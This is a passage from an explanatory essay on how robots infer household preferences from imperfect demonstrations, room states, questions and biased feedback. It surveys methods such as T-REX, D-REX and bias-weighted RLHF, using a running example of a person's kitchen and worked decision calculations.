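Here r is an attempt's total reward. None of the attempts needs to be good. If a runner's second attempt is slightly faster than the first and ranks above it, T-REX can infer a reward for speed and train a policy to run faster than in either attempt.

On simulated robots and Atari games, T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. In the robot tests, the demonstrations were ranked by their true rewards, so the rankings were more accurate than a person's would be. However, the method also worked when the rankings contained considerable errors, and it could learn from the demonstrations of a beginner who was improving.

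Later that year, Brown, Goo and Niekum, in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for somebody to do the ranking. Their method, D-REX, works like this:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator.
2. Make worse versions of the copy by adding more and more random actions.
3. Rank the versions by how much noise they contain, with the least noisy at the top.
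4. Give the ranking to T-REX.

D-REX also beat its demonstrators in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. It relies on the person doing better than chance and on random actions making things worse. It treats anything more common in the noisy versions as bad, and anything equally common in all of them as irrelevant.

Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which a robot is certain to beat the demonstrator. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an inferred reward that is wrong by up to 0.1 in each state, the guarantee holds only if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible total by more than 2 points, even if the robot optimises the inferred reward perfectly. The method is therefore more useful when the demonstrator is clearly bad at the task.

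Procrastination breaks the assumption that random actions make behaviour worse. A copy of Alice never repairs the tap, but a copy with added noise sometimes picks up a spanner and repairs it by accident. Repaired taps would then appear mostly in the versions that D-REX ranks low, so it would infer that she dislikes them. Noise ruins a simulated runner's gait, but it can improve anything a person consistently gets wrong. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that noise may not steadily worsen performance in complex domains, and proposes estimating each demonstrator's skill from the data.

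Other successors to T-REX address different weaknesses. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward function from a ranking of only part of the data, then applies it to the rest. According to *SPLASH!* (2025), T-REX struggles in long games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, probably in part because different stages of a long task are hard to compare. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) reports that its method generally held up better than T-REX when the best demonstrations were removed, although T-REX did exceptionally well at making a simulated cheetah run.

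None of these methods ranks states of a room. To use them in Alice's home, a robot would need several states of the same room and some reason to think one is better than another. It can't assume that later states are better, because houses get dirtier by themselves, and a half-painted room looks worse than it did before anyone started. It would do better to compare the living room before and after Alice tidies for her mother's visit. If the only difference is that the vase is now clean, that is good evidence that she prefers it clean when she thinks about it. But if she has also pushed the laundry under the sofa, the robot may wrongly conclude that she likes it there.

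Such a ranking would at least keep the robot from becoming certain of something false about the pans. They are in the high cupboard both before and after, so they add the same amount to both totals and cancel out, and the robot would learn nothing about them.

The equivalent of D-REX would be to imagine the room after a toddler had been loose in it and rank the real room higher. This would correctly show that Alice wants her vases whole and her books on the shelf. But the toddler would also pull down the pans, so Alice would seem to want them in the high cupboard. It is reasonable to assume that Alice's home is better than a random mess, but not that every detail of it is better.

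### Using a doubtful inference cautiously

The robot can also keep the ordinary Boltzmann inference but give it less influence, for example by raising the probability of the evidence to a power *w* between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. The evidence counts in full at *w* = 1 and not at all at *w* = 0. If *w* is 1/30, thirty days of unmoved pans count as one day, and the odds that Alice prefers the high cupboard fall from ten trillion to one to 2.7 to 1.

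But a single *w* weakens good evidence along with bad. In the earlier vase calculation, dust gave odds of 18 to 1 against her caring, and cleanliness gave 9.5 to 1 in favour. Allowing for a 60% chance that she had never paid attention to the vase reduced these to 1.6 to 1 and 4.4 to 1. Weakening alone would need a *w* of about 0.16 to reduce the odds from dust to 1.6 to 1. A clean vase would then give only 1.4 to 1, so the robot would avoid a false conclusion from dust but lose most of the evidence from a clean vase.

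The robot can also be cautious when it decides what to do. Suppose it knows only that a day without the drip is worth between 0 and 1 point to Alice, and considers all values in that range equally likely. She will be in the flat for another 30 days, and having the robot repair the tap would be 2 points of nuisance to her. The repair is then worth 30*v* − 2. The best choice depends on what the robot is being cautious about:

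| Rule | Repair | Leave alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average result | 13 | 0 | Repair |
| Highest average over the worst tenth of cases | −0.5 | 0 | Leave |
| Best worst case | −2 | 0 | Leave |
| Smallest possible regret | 2 | 28 | Repair |

Planning for the worst case protects Alice from the 2 points of nuisance of a needless repair, but may lose her 28 points of comfort. Worst-case planning would be sensible if the robot were about to throw something away. For a tap, minimising the possible regret seems better, because a needless repair does little harm.

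Bobu and colleagues suggest planning with the average reward, or giving more influence to the hypotheses with the highest β. The second rule would make the robot concentrate on what it understands best, but in Alice's kitchen the robot would be most confident about her habits.

A robot with instructions can also fall back on them. In the planning-horizon test by Shah and colleagues, the inferred reward was weak when the assumed horizon was too short, so the robot followed the instruction, and RLSP did about as well as the instruction alone.

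This result is reassuring, but it covers only one kind of error in one set of gridworlds. The apple test had no instruction, so falling back on the instruction left the robot with nothing to do. The researchers also tuned the balance between the two rewards, which would be harder in a real house.

More importantly, the fallback works only if the wrong inference is weak, and the inference about the pans is strong. Suppose the robot has seen them in the high cupboard for thirty days, assumes β = 1, and starts with a standard normal prior on how much Alice prefers that cupboard. It then estimates her preference at about 2.4 points. If an instruction to make the kitchen easier to use gives 1 point for moving the pans down, and the robot adds the two rewards with equal weight, it will leave the pans where they are.

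Shah and colleagues suggest separating the task Alice was doing from the conditions she respected while doing it, such as not breaking vases. The robot would combine only the conditions with its instructions. This would stop it from walking to Alice's door when she has sent it to a different one, but it would still have to decide whether "pans stay in the high cupboard" is one of the conditions.

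### What replaces near-optimality

Each technique fails when Alice breaks the assumption it relies on:

| Technique | Assumption in place of near-optimality | How Alice can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating β | People the robot misunderstands look erratic | She keeps the pans in the same wrong place |
| Feasible reward set | Her loss stays below a known limit | The tap drips for longer than the limit allows |
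| Shrinking average loss | She gradually stops making the same mistake | She has kept the pans there for six years |
| Ranked examples | The order of the examples is roughly right | She hides the laundry before a visit |
| Adding noise | Random changes make things worse | An accidental repair would be an improvement |
| Weakened evidence | All the evidence is unreliable to a similar degree | She overlooks dust, but cleans on purpose |
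| Falling back on instructions | Wrong inferences are weak | Her habits look like strong preferences |

For a single room, the feasible reward set seems the safest of these methods. It can work from one observation, and it covers any bias that stays within the limit. Repeating the same observation doesn't by itself make the robot more certain, provided the limit rises as Alice's losses add up. But the method is also the least decisive. For the dripping tap, the set includes both rewards under which Alice would be delighted with a repair and rewards under which she wouldn't care.

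## Asking people and combining kinds of evidence

Alice may have left her tap dripping even though she would love a repair, or because she doesn't care, and the robot can ask her which. But it can't ask about everything in the house, so it should learn what it can from how she arranges things and save its questions for the rest.

### Robots that learn from arrangements

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, studied robots that put things away on partly filled shelves. They hired 72 people online, and each person arranged six sets of household objects in a setting such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. The robot saw some of a person's earlier arrangements and part of another, and had to put the missing objects where that person had put them.

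In their method, ContextSortLM, a language model writes rules for each earlier arrangement, then merges them into a list that can give one object several acceptable places. It put 59% of objects in the right place. A method that summarised the earlier arrangements in ordinary prose managed 53%, one that used a single earlier arrangement 44%, and one that used only the partly filled shelves 37%. The methods differ in other ways too, but the figures suggest that a single state is a weaker guide than several. (The language model dated from 2023, so a current one would probably do better.)

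The researchers also asked 108 people to judge the results. In settings with several kinds of surface, 61% of them thought ContextSortLM had matched the person's preferences perfectly, compared with 7% for the prose method. The prose method did slightly better on identical shelves. ContextSortLM also gives too much weight to stray objects, so a coffee mug that somebody once left in the fridge can become part of the person's supposed preferences.

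Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, tried to identify the reasons behind an arrangement. They proposed four:

- *Spatial practicality*: the object fits well in that part of the room.
- *Habitual convenience*: objects in frequent use are easy to reach.
- *Semantic coherence*: objects for the same task are together.
- *Commonsense appropriateness*: the object is where most people would look for it.

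In an online study, 63 participants dragged objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. In each room, they arranged one set from scratch and rearranged another that was already in place. They then rated their satisfaction and answered twelve questions, three about each of four reasons for arranging objects. The answers fell into four groups that roughly matched the reasons. People who scored one standard deviation higher on spatial practicality or semantic coherence had about three times the odds of being more satisfied. The odds were 1.9 times as high for habitual convenience, and the effect of commonsense appropriateness could have been due to chance.

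Participants arranged the same objects very differently. The average overlap between two people's arrangements was 0.27, where 1 would mean the arrangements were identical. In a very small test, with four participants and ten objects each, the researchers then gave a planning program the participants' priorities, and it put between 40% and 90% of the objects where those participants had.

Neither study can distinguish an arrangement that somebody wants from one that somebody has merely left. All the participants had placed the objects on purpose a few minutes earlier, so there was no time for them to neglect the objects or for their reasons to stop applying. The rearranging task came closest to testing inertia. If many people had left objects where they found them, the rearranged rooms should have been more alike than the rooms arranged from scratch, assuming everybody started from the same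 layout. The overlap was about the same, so inertia probably mattered little once the experimenters had asked people to rearrange.

"Habitual convenience" also differs from habit in the sense of Alice's pans. Its formula penalises each object by the square of the difference between how often it is used and how easy its place is to reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If Alice's pans score 1 for use, because she uses them more than anything else, and the highest cupboard scores 0.2 for reach, the penalty is 0.64. In a lower cupboard that scores 0.8, it would be 0.04. The difference gives the robot a reason to doubt the present arrangement. But Fashae and colleagues estimated ease of reach from where participants had put things. A robot that did the same using only Alice's kitchen might infer that the highest cupboard is easy to reach, because she keeps her everyday pans there.

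### One posterior for several kinds of evidence

Alice also reveals her preferences when she corrects the robot, compares two options or says what she wants. The robot can combine all of this with the state of the room by multiplying probabilities:

P(θ | all the evidence) ∝ P(θ) × P(room | θ) × P(correction | θ) × P(comparison | θ) × P(statement | θ)

Jeon and colleagues treat each piece of evidence as a Boltzmann-rational choice, just as they treat the room as an implicit choice. The kinds of evidence differ in the options Alice chooses from and in how the robot translates an option into behaviour it can score. In a comparison, Alice picks one of two behaviours. In a correction, she picks one of all the ways she could push the robot's arm, and the robot scores the path made by smoothly bending its original path to fit the push. The robot scores a statement such as "keep the pans within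 reach" by the average reward of all the behaviours that fit it, and compares it with other things she could have said. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same scheme for six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different kinds of evidence from a perfectly rational teacher narrow down the possible reward functions. With five pieces of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because someone who demonstrates a task turns down many alternatives at once. With unlimited evidence, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can involve any two behaviours, including ones that nobody would demonstrate. But even unlimited evidence from one environment left some reward functions that the robot could tell apart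 only with evidence from other environments.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if, once we know θ, an error in one piece of evidence doesn't make an error in another more likely. Alice's habits break this condition. Suppose the robot has four pieces of evidence about her pans:

1. She keeps them in the high cupboard.
2. She puts one back there after the robot moves it.
3. She picks a photograph of the kitchen with the pans up high over one with them down low.
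4. She says "up there" when the robot asks where they go.

Suppose each of these is certain if she is acting out of habit. Otherwise, each has a probability of 75% if she prefers the high cupboard and 25% if she prefers the low one. The robot starts with even odds between the two preferences, and there is a 50% chance that she is acting out of habit.

| What the robot assumes | Odds that she prefers the high cupboard |
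|---|---|
| No habit, only independent mistakes | 81 to 1 |
| Habit affects each piece of evidence separately | 3.8 to 1 |
| One habit affects all four or none | 1.3 to 1 |

If one habit could explain all four pieces of evidence, they are weaker together than the first alone, which would give 1.4 to 1. Someone who was choosing each time would probably have acted against their preference by mistake at least once, so complete agreement among the four is partly a sign of habit.

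The robot would learn more from evidence that the habit doesn't affect. Suppose Alice puts her pans in a low cupboard in a holiday flat, and this favours the low cupboard by 3 to 1. The robot that assumed independent mistakes would still favour the high cupboard by 27 to 1, while the one that allowed for a shared habit would now favour the low one by 2.3 to 1. There seems to be little research on how often real people's errors carry over from one kind of evidence to another, so a designer would have to guess the 50%.

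### Choosing a question

A standard way to choose a question is to pick the one with the highest *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty on average:

gain = H(θ) − average over possible answers of H(θ | answer)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. Suppose Alice answers questions correctly 90% of the time, and the robot thinks there is a 38% chance that she cares about the dusty vase, as in the earlier calculation that allowed for neglect. Asking whether she would like it clean gives the robot about 0.5 bits of information. If the robot is already 99% sure that she doesn't want the vase broken, asking about that gives it only 0.02 bits.

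This rule also depends on the human model. After thirty days of unmoved pans, the robot that treated each day as a new choice put the odds that it was right about Alice's preference at ten trillion to one. It would expect to gain only a few trillionths of a bit by asking her about the pans, so it would never ask, even though her answer could correct it.

*Targeted explanations* are one way to direct questions at what a robot may have misread. When the robot built by Merker and colleagues finds a feature that varies a lot between demonstrations, it names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. For example, it says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.

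They tested this on twelve people who guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. The inferred reward improved only when people heard about the uncertain feature, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. It got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot.

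The improvement is small, and much of it came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. After an explanation, it could treat them as evidence mainly about the feature it had named. The explanation condition got worse by 0.017 when the robot gave every demonstration equal weight, and the differences between the three conditions were no longer significant when it applied the special weighting in all of them. Still, people who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem, so naming it helped them to focus. The experimenters had also told everyone to care about all four features, so the study tested whether people can teach something they have neglected to show. It did not include people who truly don't mind about a feature.

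Demonstrating again is hard work for somebody who has already struggled. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot shows two possible movements instead and asks which is better. Before it chooses its questions, it edits what it believes:

- It keeps what it learned about features that people demonstrated consistently.
- It erases what it learned about features they seem to have neglected.
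- It assumes that features a language model judges irrelevant have weights close to zero.

The information-gain rule then favours questions about the neglected features. A robot that doesn't edit its beliefs has to use its first few questions to undo the errors it picked up from the demonstrations. In simulations with one or two neglected features, editing improved the score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest single gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

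Twelve people then answered ten such questions for each of two tasks, under four conditions. Editing the robot's beliefs and telling people which feature to look at each significantly improved the inferred reward, and combining them improved it further. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although people didn't significantly prefer them. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. This matters because people who look at a single feature reveal nothing about how it trades off against the rest. In simulations where only one feature had been neglected, explanations therefore helped at first but later made the results worse.

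The editing step is the most useful part for Alice's kitchen, because a robot that suspected habit could erase what it had inferred from the pans and ask about them. But the robot would have to suspect habit first, and in the study with people, the experimenters told the robot which features were neglected. When the simulated robot wrongly flagged a feature that people had demonstrated well, it discarded good evidence and had a worse starting point.

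### Questions about personal objects

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lets a household robot see through its owner's smart glasses and ask about the things the owner is handling. When the owner drinks from a cup, the robot might ask what they usually drink from it. The robot first searches a catalogue of household tasks for any involving the cup that it may later have to do. A language model then works out what the robot would need to know about the owner to do those tasks. The model scores each gap in the robot's knowledge from 0 to 2 on relevance to the current activity and on usefulness, then multiplies the two scores. The robot asks about the gap with the highest product, or stays quiet if every product is zero.

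Unlike information gain, this rule accounts for whether an answer would be useful. But a system using it would probably never ask about the vase on Alice's high shelf, because she never handles it. It might well ask about the pans, which she lifts down most evenings.

In a laboratory furnished like a home, 18 people tidied three sets of five objects. They taught the robot on their own initiative in one round, answered its questions afterwards in another, and answered them while tidying in the third. They rated each round on seven-point scales, where higher numbers are worse:

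| | Person decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions while tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of working out what the robot still lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Need to recall what they had been doing | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The robot's questions clearly made it easier for people to know what to teach. The evidence that questions during the task interrupted people more is weak, since the three conditions didn't differ significantly overall. Eleven participants preferred questions during tidying, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves.

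One participant found it hard to explain afterwards where small objects had gone, because they had put them down "without thinking". A robot shouldn't take such placements for preferences, and asking at the time might reveal them. But the participants were only imagining that the room was their home, and Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the answers helped the robot do anything better. The results therefore show how it feels to answer, but not whether the answers were right.

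### When the answer is biased

Alice's answers can mislead the robot for the same reasons her kitchen can. If the robot asks whether the pans are all right where they are, she may say yes because she is used to them. The question also makes the high cupboard the default, and people tend to accept defaults. A better question would be where she would put the pans if she were moving in today with every cupboard empty. Even then, she may answer for an idealised version of herself, as the gym members did when they predicted more than twice as many visits as they made.

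Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to reduce the influence of biased answers. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and the developers train the model on a reward inferred from those comparisons. Developers usually use one β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask another language model how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and set

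β = 1 / (1 + exp(*g* × (p − *c*)))

where p is the estimated probability of bias, *c* is a cut-off and *g* sets how sharply β falls around it. A choice that looks unbiased gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0.

They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, where people give too much weight to the first thing they hear. They simulated human feedback that favored the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training on this feedback, 67.6% after training with a varying β, and only about 1.7% after training with a fixed β.

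The choice of fixed β made almost no difference, because a single β only sets the scale of the rewards and the answer chosen most often still gets the highest reward. With three biased choices against one good one, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if β for the biased choices is less than a third of β for the good one. If β is 0.9 for the good choice, for example, 0.2 for the biased choices is low enough but 0.5 is not.

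The method's performance therefore depends on how reliably its judge recognises each bias. For biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, performance improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For those it recognised less than 55% of the time, performance improved by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct a judge whose answers were consistently reversed.

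The examples could be labeled because these questions had correct answers. Nobody has such a label for Alice's pans. To decide whether her "yes" is biased, the judge would have to know whether she wants the pans up there, which is what the robot was asking. Lowering β for the answers the judge doubts would at least stop the robot from becoming too sure of them, as long as those are the biased ones.

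### Leave it, tidy it or ask?

Suppose the robot finds the dusty vase on the high shelf and can leave it, wipe it, or ask Alice first. Let *p* be the probability that she wants it clean. Wiping it is worth G = 6 points to her if she does, and costs her L = 1 point of annoyance if she doesn't. A question costs her C = 1 point of interruption, and for now we assume she answers correctly. If leaving the vase counts as zero, then

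wipe = *p* × G − (1 − *p*) × L

ask = *p* × G − C

Suppose the vase also holds a bunch of dried flowers, grey with dust, and the robot could throw them away. Doing so would be worth 6 points if Alice wants them gone, but they may be from her wedding, and she couldn't get them back. We set L at 20 points and keep the other numbers the same.

| Decision | *p* | Leave | Act | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
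| Wipe the vase, assuming she acts near-optimally | 5% | 0 | −0.65 | −0.70 | Leave |
| Wipe the vase, allowing for neglect | 38% | 0 | 1.66 | 1.28 | Wipe |
| Throw away the flowers | 38% | 0 | −10.12 | 1.28 | Ask |
| Throw away the flowers, if her answers are right 90% of the time | 38% | 0 | −10.12 | −0.19 | Leave |

The near-optimality assumption makes the robot leave the vase dusty without asking about it. Once the robot allows for neglect, it should wipe the vase without asking, even though Alice probably doesn't care. Asking would always lose her a point, whereas wiping loses her one only if she doesn't want the vase clean.

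When Alice's answers are reliable, asking is better than leaving things alone if *p* × G is more than C, and better than acting if (1 − *p*) × L is more than C. An irreversible action has a large L, so the robot should usually ask first, but a large L also makes a wrong answer more harmful. With these numbers, the robot should ask about the flowers only if Alice would answer correctly more than about 91% of the time. If she might say "throw it all out" without remembering what is in the vase, the robot should show her the flowers when it asks, or leave them alone.

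The burden of a question also varies. One question a day may hardly bother Alice, but forty would, and participants in the smart-glasses study disagreed about when they wanted to be asked. The robot could save its questions for a quiet moment, since the vase and the flowers aren't urgent.

It could also put the flowers in a labelled box, so that the action is reversible. Suppose this gains 5 points if she wants them gone and loses 2 if she has to fetch them back. The expected value is 0.38 × 5 − 0.62 × 2, or about 0.7, which is better than leaving them. But this depends on her noticing that they are missing, and she may not have looked at that shelf for a year.
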